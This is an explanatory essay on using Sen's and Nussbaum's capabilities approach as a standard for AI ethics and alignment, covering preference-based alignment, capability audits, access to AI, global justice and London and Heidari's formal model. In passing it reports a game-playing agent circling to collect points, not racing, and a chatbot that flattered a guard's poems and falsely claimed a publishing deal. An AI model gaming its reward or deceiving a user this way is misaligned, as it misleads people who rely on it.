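# The capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum as a standard for AI ethics and alignment

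## What is the capabilities approach, and why prefer it to preferences or welfare as a standard for AI?

The capabilities approach judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in *Equality of What?* (1979) and developed it over the following decade. He argued against judging people's lives by their welfare, meaning happiness or satisfied desire, or by their resources. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on the approach. Its best-known use is in development, where the United Nations Development Programme adopted it as a broader alternative to growth in income per head. Some philosophers and computer scientists now propose it as a standard for AI systems.

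The word "capability" can be confusing because AI researchers also use it to mean something a model can do. In Sen's sense, a capability belongs to a person, and "model ability" is a clearer term for what AI researchers mean.

### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a person who is legally free to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there.

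Sen's standard example of the difference between functioning and capability is fasting versus starving. Two people may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning, though one could eat and has chosen not to while the other has no food. They would score the same on a nutrition survey, but Sen thinks the freedom to eat matters in its own right.

However, capability depends on how good the lives open to a person are, not just on how many options she has. If a health service rids a region of malaria, people there lose the "option" of living in a malarial area, but their capability grows because better lives are open to them. Opportunities must also be assessed in combination. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but not both, and how free she is depends on the combinations open to her.

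Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning. A bicycle gives a healthy adult a great deal of mobility in the Netherlands, which has flat ground and cycle paths, but almost none in a desert. It also gives little to someone who never learned to ride, or to a woman in a place where custom forbids women to cycle. Counting bicycles is therefore a poor way to find out who can get around, and so is asking people how they feel about their bicycles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes a person without legs who finds a bicycle delightful but still has no transport.

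Capabilities are harder to observe than functionings, and so harder to measure. They are also the wrong thing to look at when a person cannot make the relevant choice. An infant or a person with advanced dementia cannot choose whether to be well nourished, so the duty is to make sure that she is.

### Sen's comparisons and Nussbaum's thresholds

Sen and Nussbaum agree that we should look at people's doings and beings, that each person counts as an end, and that a just society should secure opportunities and leave people to choose among them. But they use the approach for different purposes.

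Sen asks who is worse off than whom, and whether a given change would make a society less unjust. He thinks we can answer these questions without a picture of the perfectly just society. We also don't need full agreement on how much each capability should count. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, respectively. Call that fraction *r*. One unit of literacy with two of health scores *r* + 2, and two of literacy with one of health scores 2*r* + 1. The first combination scores higher by 1 − *r*, which is positive for all four people, so they can agree on the ranking while disagreeing about the weights.

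Nussbaum wants to say what everyone has a claim to. Her ten central capabilities are:

1. life, which means not dying early
2. bodily health, which includes having enough food and a home
3. bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
4. use of the senses, imagination and thought, which education helps to develop
5. emotions, such as love and grief
6. practical reason, which includes forming one's own idea of a good life
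7. affiliation with other people
8. living in relation to other species
9. play
10. control over one's environment

Nussbaum argues that each capability on her list is necessary for a life "worthy of the dignity of a human being". She holds that every government should guarantee each one up to a threshold, and that anyone left below this minimum is wronged. She calls the theory partial because it leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds. Sen has always declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks the people concerned should decide what belongs on it through public reasoning.

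### Why not preferences, and why not a single scale of welfare?

Economists commonly treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, and AI developers do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, people say which of several answers they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

Sen objects to using preferences as a standard because people who can expect little learn to want little, a pattern known as adaptive preferences. He names the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the housewife resigned to her role, who "all tend to come to terms with their respective predicaments". A government or AI assistant that gives help in proportion to how strongly people want it will give the least to those who have learned to want least. Measuring happiness instead does not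 solve this problem. Sen imagines a disabled person who draws much pleasure from little, and an able-bodied person who is hard to please. A rule that aims to make the two equally happy gives more resources to the able-bodied person.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that it is enough for defenders of preferences to count only what a person would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. When someone's preferences shift to suit an oppressive or addictive environment, she has not learned or unlearned any facts, so we cannot decide which set of preferences to serve by asking what she would want with better information.

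The argument from adaptation risks paternalism, however. To call a preference adaptive, one needs an independent view of what the person lacks, and anyone with such a view may be tempted to impose it. This is why the emphasis on opportunity matters so much to Sen and Nussbaum. A woman content with a life at home may go on living it, but they want her to have had the option of living otherwise. That answers much of the worry about paternalism, but someone still has to decide which opportunities are worth securing.

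The other argument is against measuring everything on one scale. Suppose we measure a person's welfare as *W* = *ah* + *bp*, where *h* is her health, *p* is her political freedom, and *a* and *b* are the weights we give them. If she loses one unit of political freedom and gains *b*/*a* units of health, *W* is unchanged, even though she has less say in how she is governed. A threshold standard requires *h* and *p* each to reach a separate minimum, so extra health can't make up for too little freedom. Nussbaum accordingly holds that no one may trade the ten central capabilities off against one another.

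Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism of the reward and utility functions used in AI research, which express the value of every outcome as one number. Their example is a person choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a richer country without political freedoms. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equal. If she did regard them as equal, a slightly higher salary in the second country would make her prefer it, but in fact it might not. Assigning a number to each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

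Adding up welfare across people on a single scale does further harm. The total is largest when each extra dollar goes where it buys the most welfare. Because people who are ill or disabled are expensive to help, a society that maximised the total would move resources away from them.

The argument about scales counts against any single number, including a single number for capability, but not against a theory of welfare that keeps several scores separate. Sen does not object to weights, only to the demand that everyone adopt the same ones. A theory that refuses to trade capabilities off against each other also gives no guidance on which threshold to choose when a state can afford to bring people up to only one of two. The case against welfare as such rests mostly on adaptation.

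### Gabriel's six alignment targets

An alignment target is whatever an AI system is meant to serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six targets, mainly for the simple case of one person with one AI agent. He orders them so that each responds to faults in the one before.

An agent that follows *instructions* may take them too literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. An agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the person's *expressed intentions* would be better, but people form foolish and harmful intentions, and a fast system will often have to act when no one has formed any intention. The agent could instead infer what the person wants from her behaviour and serve her *revealed preferences*, but Gabriel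 finds both technical and moral problems with this. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour shows little about what people prefer in emergencies and other rare situations. People also want things that harm themselves or others. Gabriel also quotes Sen on adaptation: a system that responds only to preferences may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

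A standard based on *informed preferences*, those a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts, avoids some mistakes but does not rule out bad aims. As David Hume argued, a perfectly rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or someone else.

Gabriel discusses capabilities under the fifth target, *interests or well-being*, where the agent does what is objectively best for the person. He presents them as the account of welfare that economists of human development have worked out. On this account, people fare well when they can exercise certain core capabilities, which both support a flourishing life and form part of it. In favour of this target, he argues that people disagree less about the main elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want, and that measures based on capabilities have found some acceptance across cultures. He adds that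 an agent that serves people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and that one that attends to the interests of a whole group is less likely to harm anyone in it. He proposes that, as a rough limit on its acceptable use alongside safety, AI should not act against human interests.

Gabriel still finds this target incomplete, because something can be in my interest without my having a right to it. Stealing may benefit me, but it is still wrong, except perhaps in very special circumstances. A society might avert violence by punishing an innocent scapegoat, but that would be wrong too. We also need a way to settle trade-offs between different people's interests and claims, and to decide whose interests count, including those of future people and animals. Some values, such as that of the natural environment in itself, may not correspond to anyone's interests. He therefore prefers the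 sixth target, *values*, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can leave room for instructions and interests while setting limits to both. Someone has to choose these principles, and most of the rest of his paper is about fair ways to do so.

### Does the objection reach capabilities as entitlements?

Gabriel's classification leaves out the difference between doing what is best for a person and protecting her capability. If she is fasting, an agent that does what is best for her has a reason to make her eat, while one that protects her capability has a reason to keep food within her reach but no reason to make her eat it. Sen also allows that people value freedoms that do them no good, such as the freedom to give up a promising career and fight for justice in dangerous places, and "interests" is a poor name for these freedoms.

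The objection about rights and trade-offs is harder to assess, because its force depends on how one uses capabilities. If an AI system maximises total capability across everyone, Gabriel's objection holds in full. Punishing the scapegoat destroys one person's capabilities but preserves those of several others, so it produces a larger total.

Nussbaum's central capabilities, which include life and bodily integrity, are entitlements of each human being. Earlier in the same paper, Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that "resist aggregation". An entitlement to a threshold level of a capability is such a claim, so the crowd's benefits do not outweigh the harm to the scapegoat. On this reading, Nussbaum's theory already includes some of the justice that Gabriel wants to add to an account of interests.

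Nussbaum's list of minimum capability levels does not contain everything an alignment target needs. A system told to minimize the number of people below the threshold would still hand over a scapegoat to be killed if his death prevented violence that would push more people below it. Protecting him requires a rule about what an agent may do to a person, and whoever turns the list into an alignment target has to add that rule. The threshold also doesn't settle who should get the only dose of a medicine when two patients need it, since both have a claim to it. Nussbaum deliberately leaves open how to decide between two people who are both comfortably above the threshold.

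Nussbaum partly answers the question of whose interests count by including every human being on earth, however severely disabled. Including future people and animals requires further argument, which other versions of the approach could supply. Forests and rivers are harder to include, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that protecting them might be difficult to justify with a capability theory in the Western philosophical tradition.

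So the objection defeats capability as a quantity to maximise, but only weakens capability as an entitlement. The entitlement version is probably harder to build. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, and Gabriel suspects that this makes it easier to combine with theories that tell us to maximise something than with theories on which people should have enough, or have rights.

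### Other proposals to move beyond preferences

Three more recent papers also criticize preferences as a standard and propose other replacements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with the standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and would have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They cite Sen and Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available and on the difficulty of equating a person's welfare with her preferences. They do not propose capabilities as the target, but they say a good assistant respects a person's autonomy and equips her to make an informed choice, which resembles protecting an opportunity.

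*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-authored, argues that aligning an AI system with its operator achieves little if the operator's goals conflict with what people value. It proposes aligning companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems, using "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions that separate what a person cares about from passing wants and addictions. The paper draws on Sen to argue against revealed preference. One of its examples of a thick model is Alex John London and Hoda Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which defines well-being by capabilities and functionings. The paper therefore treats the capabilities approach as one way to carry out its programme, but does not rank it above the others.

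*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It points out that a user may prefer flattery to truth, and it cites Sen in arguing that social conditions shape what people prefer and value. It declines to choose between theories of the good life and would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. Its dimensions of flourishing come from psychology and sociology and include health, agency, social connection and material security. These overlap a good deal with Nussbaum's list, but the paper does not set a minimum level that everyone is entitled to.

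## What does the approach say about the ethics and justice of AI systems?

Most philosophers who have applied the capabilities approach to AI use it to judge how AI affects people, rather than propose it as an alignment target. They include people who have no access to AI and those whose land and labour are used to make it.

Coeckelbergh's *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2009) is an early application of the approach to AI. Critics had argued that robots could not give elderly people good care because they cannot meet social and emotional needs. Coeckelbergh proposes using Nussbaum's ten central capabilities as criteria for good care and judging each technology case by case. He warns against setting the standard so high that much existing human care would also fail it.

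### Auditing an AI tool by its conversion factors

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) offer a more general account. They start from the idea that ethics is about how we ought to live, so anything that widens or narrows people's capabilities matters ethically. AI tools do this on a large scale, for example when a bank uses one to decide who gets a mortgage. On this view, a tool is ethically controversial when it harms central capabilities, even if it breaks no law.

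This test is very broad, since bicycles and school-leaving ages affect capabilities too. Its value depends on whether anyone can tell how a particular tool affects capabilities, and Ratti and Graves themselves raise the objection that this may be difficult. Developers already struggle to say whether a design violates existing AI ethics principles such as autonomy and justice, and it seems just as hard to say whether a design harms affiliation or practical reason. Ratti and Graves may have replaced one vague framework with another that has "a much heavier theoretical background".

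They reply that we should look at conversion factors, which are the things people need in order to benefit from a tool. A developer may have no idea what her tool does for human dignity, but she can work out what these factors are.

Ratti and Graves's main example is a widely used American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The developers had used spending on health care as a proxy for need, and the scores looked fair to both groups as predictions of spending. But spending reflects illness only among people who can get care when they are ill, which depends on conversion factors such as insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic. Ratti and Graves conclude that the developers had assumed everyone had these, so the tool worked well only for people who did.

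The example partly supports them. Comparing the scores with patients' actual health reveals this bias without any theory of capabilities. Asking about conversion factors might have exposed the problem before anyone used the tool, though that question is easier to think of once the problem is known.

Ratti and Graves then describe how a company could audit a tool during development. They imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to pick out, from health records, the patients who would benefit most. The auditors first decide which capability the tool is supposed to expand. Here it is health, and Ratti and Graves follow the work of Jennifer Prah Ruger in counting a person's ability to pursue her own health goals as well as how healthy she is. The auditors also need to find out which conversion factors patients must have to benefit, which takes sociological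 research as well as philosophy. The audit itself has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, from defining the problem to testing the model.
2. Software searches this account for places where the developers used data about conversion factors or made assumptions about them. The auditors choose the search terms with help from other experts.
3. The auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, compare the results with what they have learned about patients' conversion factors. They can also use standard statistical tests for unfairness between groups.
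4. The auditors and developers discuss the findings, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design.

In the diabetes example, they would have several issues to discuss. The meals may require a freezer and a microwave, which people without secure housing may not have. The developers may have left out scanned records because these contain many errors, but such records may come from areas with poor services. If a patient's test results are missing, she may have had no transport to the clinic, ignored her doctor's advice, or carefully tested herself at home without reporting the results. The developers need to know which before they decide how to handle the missing data. And if the company measures success by patients' own glucose tests, it assumes that patients understand their own health better than most people do.

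Developers can answer questions like these, so the reply makes the framework more usable than a list of principles. However, it mostly helps them find people who would miss out, and doesn't say how many such people are too many or how much the company should spend on reaching them. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. They suggest that a threshold such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone would make the design problem easier, but someone still has to choose it. They also audit for health alone, to keep the example simple, although Nussbaum forbids trade-offs between central capabilities. If the programme improved patients' health by monitoring what they ate at home, an audit for health could miss their loss of privacy.

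The second step also has a weakness, because software can search only what the developers wrote down. A team that never thought about freezers won't mention them, and the auditors will notice the omission only if they have learned from their own research to look for it.

A simple checklist of who can't use the product would also identify the freezer case, so that case may not show that the theory adds anything. I think the theory's contribution is clearest on choice.

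A programme that gave patients no say in what they ate could pass an audit that looked only at blood sugar, but Ratti and Graves would count the lack of choice against it.

Ratti and Graves have not tried their audit on a real tool. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, addresses an earlier stage, when designers are deciding what to build, but also uses a hypothetical product, a therapy chatbot. Capability sensitive design adds Nussbaum's list of capabilities to an older method guided by what the people affected value, which gives designers a basis for asking what those people ought to value. Jacobs and IJsselsteijn, in *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, acknowledge that capability sensitive design had existed only in theory, and discuss it with design experts.

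In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), like Sen, want the people concerned to choose which capabilities an AI project should expand, rather than start from a fixed list. They point out that Coeckelbergh relied on Nussbaum's list without asking patients. They recommend discussion over a simple vote, because a majority might vote for a polluting factory next to other people's homes.

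### Does justice require access to AI?

Buccella (2022), in *"AI for all" is a matter of social justice*, argues that a society that relies on AI is unjust unless everyone has access to AI. The argument is that a just society guarantees everyone the basic capabilities, so it must give people access to whatever they need to exercise or refuse them. Some technologies transform a society so thoroughly that they become one of the things people need, and Buccella thinks AI is such a technology.

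Buccella's argument depends on what she means by "transform". She compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and claims that it changes how we determine whether anyone has a capability at all, as well as giving people new ways to be healthy or make friends. For example, the standard for being in good health shifts as doctors gain more data and better ways to analyse it. She discusses seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities in this way. She admits that she has no principled criterion for when AI has transformed a capability, but hopes that her examples together make up for this.

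Some examples of AI's benefits don't show that justice requires access to AI, because they show only that other people can use it to protect someone's capabilities. If forecasters use machine learning to predict a flood, people in the valley need a warning and a way out, but they don't need access to machine learning. The argument for access is stronger for job applications. Where employers use software to sort applicants, someone who can't get online or doesn't know how the software works is at a disadvantage. One possible criterion is whether a person without access to AI falls below a threshold of capability that she could once have reached without it. Justice would then require access in some areas of life but not in others.

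In *AI and Social Justice*, on the Blog of the APA, Buccella distinguishes practical access to AI, the ability to use it, from intellectual access, the ability to learn about it. Practical access requires at least a computer, high-speed internet and some basic software. Intellectual access includes education about how AI works and where it goes wrong. She argues that governments must offer both kinds of access, though people are free to decline them.

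For Nussbaum, a capability includes the freedom not to exercise it, so people may decline. Buccella imagines a patient from an ethnic minority whose doctor recommends a treatment based on an AI system's analysis. Medical data often reflect past bias, so the patient can choose freely only if she can find out whom the data describe and learn about algorithmic bias. Buccella doesn't want to force patients to do this research themselves, so she wants a public authority with its own AI tools to make sure that refusing is a real option.

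But refusing AI is different from refusing a functioning. Someone who fasts can still eat, whereas a patient who refuses AI still wants to be healthy, and if good health care has come to depend on AI, she loses the capability itself. Buccella's analogy has the same problem. She imagines a city where bicycles are the only means of transport, and says the government should offer free bicycles and lessons to anyone who wants them and make sure no one suffers discrimination for declining. But the people who decline still can't get across town. If the city runs buses for them, they can refuse bicycles and still get around, but then bicycles are no longer the only means of transport.

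So people are free to opt out of AI only if they have a good enough alternative, such as a doctor who can make a diagnosis without it or a person who reads job applications. Buccella comes close to this view in her essay for the Blog of the APA, which says that groups affected by algorithmic bias should be able to appeal against decisions made with AI or veto its use. They need such rights because avoiding AI does not stop others from using it, so an applicant who has never used a chatbot may still lose a job because of an algorithm. Buccella's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that justice requires access to AI or to an adequate alternative, which is weaker than her own conclusion. Alternatives may become expensive to maintain as more institutions depend on AI.

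### Mining, data work and the global spread of benefits

AI also affects the people who supply its materials and labour, whether or not they use it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2024) focus on low- and middle-income countries. They argue that AI puts "downward pressure" on people's ability to reach the thresholds for Nussbaum's central capabilities. They find this pressure on every capability except play, which they list but do not analyse.

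AI hardware requires minerals such as cobalt, copper, lithium, nickel, tin and tantalum. Tin mining on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung has damaged farms, forests, coral reefs and fish supplies. The chipmaker Nvidia reports smelters and refiners from these islands in its supply chain, and disclosed in 2024 that 37 of the 237 in that chain get minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. Conflict linked to mining in the Congo has killed thousands of people and displaced millions. Sahebi and Formosa argue that the loss of food and clean water threatens life and bodily health, and that the violence threatens bodily integrity, affiliation and control over one's environment. Environmental damage also harms people's relations with other species and the emotional lives of Indigenous communities who regard the natural world as a living being.

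This evidence shows that mining does serious harm and that AI companies buy some of the minerals. It doesn't show how much of the harm is due to AI, since smartphones, televisions and fridges need minerals too.

The evidence on data work is more specific to AI. *Time* magazine found that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling hate speech and violent and sexual material to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. Researchers who studied three centres in Kenya and Uganda run by the same contractor, Sama, reported insecure work, strict control and sexual harassment. Sahebi and Formosa argue that trauma and long hours threaten life and bodily health, and that abuse and lack of control at work threaten bodily integrity, affiliation and control over one's environment. They see repetitive, fragmented work that develops few skills as also affecting thought, emotions and practical reason, though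 less directly.

They consider the objection that these jobs provide an income workers might not otherwise have. They reply that rich countries already take far more from poorer ones through unequal exchange than they give in aid, and will receive most of the benefits of AI. They add that data workers may lose more complex skills and may eventually lose their jobs to automation. Much of this concerns inequality between countries and doesn't settle whether a particular worker has better opportunities with the job or without it. Counting the loss of her job as a harm also implies that the job does her some good.

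A better reply would appeal to thresholds. A worker can be better off with a job and still fall below the minimum for bodily health, which gives her a valid complaint on Nussbaum's theory. But this does not support Sahebi and Formosa's claim that AI makes people worse off. That claim requires comparing people's lives with what they would have been without AI. The evidence on data work better supports the claim that AI companies benefit from the labour of people who lack what everyone should have.

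The causal link is more direct in military uses. Sahebi and Formosa cite a 2024 report that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as targets, with minimal human oversight. If the report is accurate, the system helped determine whom the military would try to kill.

Sahebi and Formosa also argue that poorer countries will miss out on many of AI's benefits. They cite a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with the largest gains in North America and China. They also cite 2023 tests in which ChatGPT performed worse in languages with little text online, such as Javanese. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so these tests are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

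A person can also miss out on a benefit without losing a capability. A Javanese speaker with a bad chatbot is no worse off than she was before chatbots existed, unless AI has raised the standard she must meet to learn or find work. Buccella describes this kind of change, and evidence that it has happened would strengthen the case for calling unequal access an injustice.

Sahebi and Formosa admit that it is hard to say where the thresholds lie in different countries. They think the pressure is serious enough anyway, because many of the people concerned are already near or below them. The argument is convincing in the case of a child who works in a mine, but less so in the case of someone whose language AI handles badly.

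Sahebi and Formosa also concede that much of what they describe is not unique to AI, and they do not try to show that AI is worse than other industries. AI companies are still responsible, since Nussbaum holds that multinational corporations have a responsibility to promote capabilities wherever they operate. But the overlap with other industries affects how governments should regulate. Rules on tin mining should cover tin for fridges as well as for AI chips, whereas rules on mental health support for people who label traumatic material can be aimed at AI companies. Sahebi and Formosa also want governments to require capability impact assessments before companies deploy AI in areas such as health care and education. An assessment modelled on Ratti and Graves's audit would leave out miners and data workers, because that audit covers what people need to benefit from the finished tool.

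### Automation and public policy

Other authors apply the approach to work more generally. *The future of work* (Santoni de Sio et al., 2021) argues that compensating the losers from automation with a basic income is not enough, and that society should deliberate about how AI develops, with attention to people's different capabilities. *AI as threat or friend to workers?* (Siapka, 2026) proposes that the UK judge automation by whether it turns higher productivity into wider capabilities for everyone, creates opportunities for meaningful work and leisure, and replaces dehumanising tasks. This standard would favour using AI to take over dangerous work and count against using it only to get more output from each worker. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* similarly holds that development depends more on how people choose to use AI than on what the models can do.

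### Gabriel's Rawlsian alternative

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) uses John Rawls's theory of justice instead of the capabilities approach. Rawls's principles apply to the main institutions of society, and Gabriel argues that they now apply to AI because it helps to determine who gets bail, welfare and credit. In his view, citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which institutions use AI. Its use must also respect basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and any inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

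Rawls assesses inequalities by people's shares of primary goods, which include income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Two people with the same income count as equal in that respect, even if one is disabled and has to spend much of her income on transport. Taking conversion factors into account would show the difference. But Gabriel's standard still gives guidance once everyone is above Nussbaum's thresholds. It would require the design for a welfare system that did more for the worst off, if there were two to choose from.

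## What would an AI system have to do to respect people's capabilities?

Nussbaum's list sets out what everyone is owed, but an AI developer also needs a rule about what a system may do to a particular person. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023; later version in *Minds and Machines*, 2024) proposes one. It puts the capabilities approach into mathematical form to give ethicists and developers a shared vocabulary.

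### The lives open to a person

The model starts with a person's resources, such as money, housing and information, and includes an AI system among them if she can get hold of it. It divides conversion factors into her own characteristics, such as her eyesight, and the conditions of her society, such as its roads and libraries. She can exchange some resources for others and choose how to use them, but the model treats her characteristics and her society as fixed when she chooses.

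London and Heidari write a person's life, meaning everything she does and is, as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *x* is her resources, *s* her society, *c* her characteristics and *f* the way she uses her resources. Q is the set of lives she can reach by choosing *x* and *f*. Q can shrink even if she keeps everything she owns. For example, if her legs weaken, a two-storey house may no longer give her safe shelter.

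London and Heidari then score every life on the central capabilities in Nussbaum's list. Q* is the part of Q that meets the threshold for every capability. They let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because some profound disabilities make the usual minimum impossible to reach.

London and Heidari also score every life by the person's own goals. The scores reflect her life plan, not a passing desire she would reject on reflection. Sen's formal version gave each life a single number, but London and Heidari keep a separate score for each goal, because some people's values can't all be measured on one scale. One life beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. M is the set of lives in Q that no other life in Q beats.

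Suppose an older woman can live in her own home or in her daughter's. She values independence and family, and health and control over her environment each have a threshold of 3.

| Life | Health | Control | Independence | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own home | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Daughter's home | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Own home, with a monitor imposed on her | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Own home, with a monitor she can switch off | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

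At first only the top two lives are open to her. Both meet the thresholds, so both are in Q*. Her own home is better for independence and her daughter's is better for family, so neither beats the other and both are in M.

### Two conditions for a permissible interaction

An interaction, in this model, is anything another person or an AI system does that changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. It can affect people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whose CV a program rejects. London and Heidari give two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

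1. If Q* contains at least one life beforehand, it must still contain at least one afterwards.
2. For every life in M beforehand, the person must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values.

Condition 1 is weak, since an interaction could remove all but one of the decent lives open to a person and still meet it. But it protects Gabriel's scapegoat, which a list of minimum levels did not, because killing him leaves him with no life above the thresholds, however many other people his death saves.

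Now suppose the daughter installs a monitor that reports her mother's movements, and her mother has no say. The mother's health score at home rises from 5 to 7, and both lives still open to her meet the thresholds, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 fails because a life that scored 8 for independence used to be open to her, and the best she can now get is 5. A survey of her health would record the improvement but not the loss of independence.

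Condition 2 also rules out other people making trade-offs for her. If the monitor lowered her independence only from 8 to 7 and raised her family score to 9, she might welcome the trade-off, but imposing it on her would still break the condition. Her daughter can still offer her the monitor and let her decide.

Condition 2 protects a life that is among her best by her own values, even if it falls below a threshold, because M comes from Q and not from Q*. London and Heidari give the example of someone who finds her job fulfilling and works longer hours than she has to. They think respect for her life plan counts against forcing her to take time off, as long as she is free to do so.

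### Which benefits are meaningful?

Almost any product benefits someone in a weak sense. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. She may enjoy that, but for most people it does little to advance a life plan. Carnegie Mellon University, where London and Heidari work, quotes London as saying, "It is difficult to do things that are really beneficial."

London and Heidari count a benefit as meaningful, and call it assistance, if it improves either Q*, as measured by the central capabilities, or M, as measured by the person's own goals. Their examples of improving Q* include AI systems that locate people in collapsed buildings or plan routes for aid after a disaster. To improve M, condition 2 must hold and at least one newly available life must be better than a life that was in M. An AI system that plans meals and keeps track of groceries could do this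 for someone in the early stages of cognitive decline who loves to cook.

A monitor that the older woman can switch off is the second form of assistance. It adds to her options a life that scores 8 for independence and 5 for family, which is better than her present life at home, and she can still move in with her daughter. Her health improves as much as it did with the imposed monitor.

### Paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

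London and Heidari allow that it is occasionally right to override someone's choice for her own good. They adapt an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls her off. They consider paternalism justified when four things are true:

- the person who intervenes knows what the other would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly
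- she is ignorant of a fact that would change her choice
- there is no way to tell her in time
- the burden on her does not outweigh what she would otherwise lose

AI systems can occasionally meet these criteria. A person might install software before a night out to stop herself sending messages while drunk, or a car might brake when its driver is distracted. But London and Heidari want to keep paternalism to a minimum, because anyone who guesses at another person's values will often be wrong.

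Paternalism is unjustified if it fails any of the four criteria. One of their examples is a monitor installed by someone who puts an older person's safety first, when she cares more about privacy. They apply the criteria less consistently to dangerous sports. They suggest that society can reasonably prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and say that a ban meant to protect the climbers must meet the criteria for justified paternalism. But a climber who knows the risks already has all the relevant information, so a ban would be unjustified in her case.

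The other failures differ in how one person gets another to act, and why:

- *Coercion* uses force, or a threat to make someone's options worse, by a person who has no independent right to do so. The daughter would coerce her mother if she threatened to stop helping her unless she accepted the monitor. An online jobs platform could coerce applicants by demanding private data in return for access to vacancies.
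- *Deception* works by controlling information. The daughter might hide how much the monitor records, or a company might conceal how its product uses data.
- *Exploitation* steers someone towards what brings material gain to somebody else, without regard to her life plan. Ransomware does this by coercion, and some manipulative website designs do it without any outright lie.
- *Domination* is the general case, in which someone has enough power to get a person to do what he wants, whatever her own values are. London and Heidari's example is control over the political information that a social media platform shows its users.

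These wrongs usually violate condition 2, and the serious cases often violate condition 1 as well. But the changes in Q do not show which wrong has occurred. Using the same monitor is paternalistic if the daughter wants to keep her mother safe and exploitative if she wants to sell the recordings, so someone who applies the model has to know the daughter's motive.

The formulas don't capture one kind of exploitation. A company may offer a poor worker a new option on unfair terms, and she may accept it freely and with full information. London and Heidari argue that this breaks condition 1, because the capability for affiliation includes being treated as a moral equal. But condition 1 fails only if Q* becomes empty, and an offer that she is free to refuse removes nothing from Q*. London and Heidari mention poorly paid workers in low- and middle-income countries who help to develop AI. Some of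 these workers may have had no life above the thresholds to begin with, in which case condition 1 does not apply to them. The complaint that these workers are treated unfairly is a good one, but it needs a principle of fairness that the two conditions do not contain.

Chatbots raise a different problem for the definition of deception, because the definition involves someone who prefers that the victim live in a certain way. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. He later took more than five hundred printed pages of the conversation to the company's office in Hangzhou. It may be that nobody wanted him to go to that meeting. A life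 with the contract was never open to him either, so by condition 2 he lost at most his time and effort and whatever else he might have done with them.

### A definition of alignment

London and Heidari use the model to redefine value alignment. They call an AI system aligned if it meets both conditions and assists the people it affects. The requirement to assist matters because a system that did nothing would meet both conditions. A system is misaligned if people are led to depend on it when it fails to respect them as agents, reduces their real freedom or sets back their life plans.

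London and Heidari argue that this definition serves AI safety as well as AI ethics, because a system that met it would be less likely to do harm on any scale. The definition does cover both, since a catastrophe that killed millions would break condition 1 for each person killed, just as a fatal error by a medical system breaks it for one patient. However, much of the work on AI safety is about how to make a powerful system keep to any standard and how to check that it does, and the definition gives that work a goal without providing a method.

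The definition may also be too demanding. A delivery robot that passes a pedestrian without getting in her way has done nothing for her, but it doesn't seem misaligned.

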